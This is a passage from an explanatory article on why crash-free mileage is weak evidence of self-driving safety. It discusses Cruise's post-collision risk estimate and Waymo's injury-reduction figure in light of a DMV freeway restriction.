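Even 100 million miles is a short distance for measuring the rarest failures. If a type of crash never occurred over that distance, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 33 million miles. Cruise estimated that its software's faulty response after a collision could risk a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles before the dragging. At the estimated rate, the chance of such an event over that distance was 5% to 39%, so a clean record until then would have been weak evidence that the software was safe.

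Counts of injury crashes also exclude most of the failures during the power cut and on the freeways. If a car blocks a street or drives between cones without hitting anyone, its miles are still counted as safe.

The 82% figure is still relevant to the freeway restriction, because if the same advantage held on freeways, moving those trips to human drivers would lead to more injuries. But an overall figure can't show whether the advantage holds on freeways or near road works. Before the cars return to freeways, the DMV requires Waymo to provide more specific evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.
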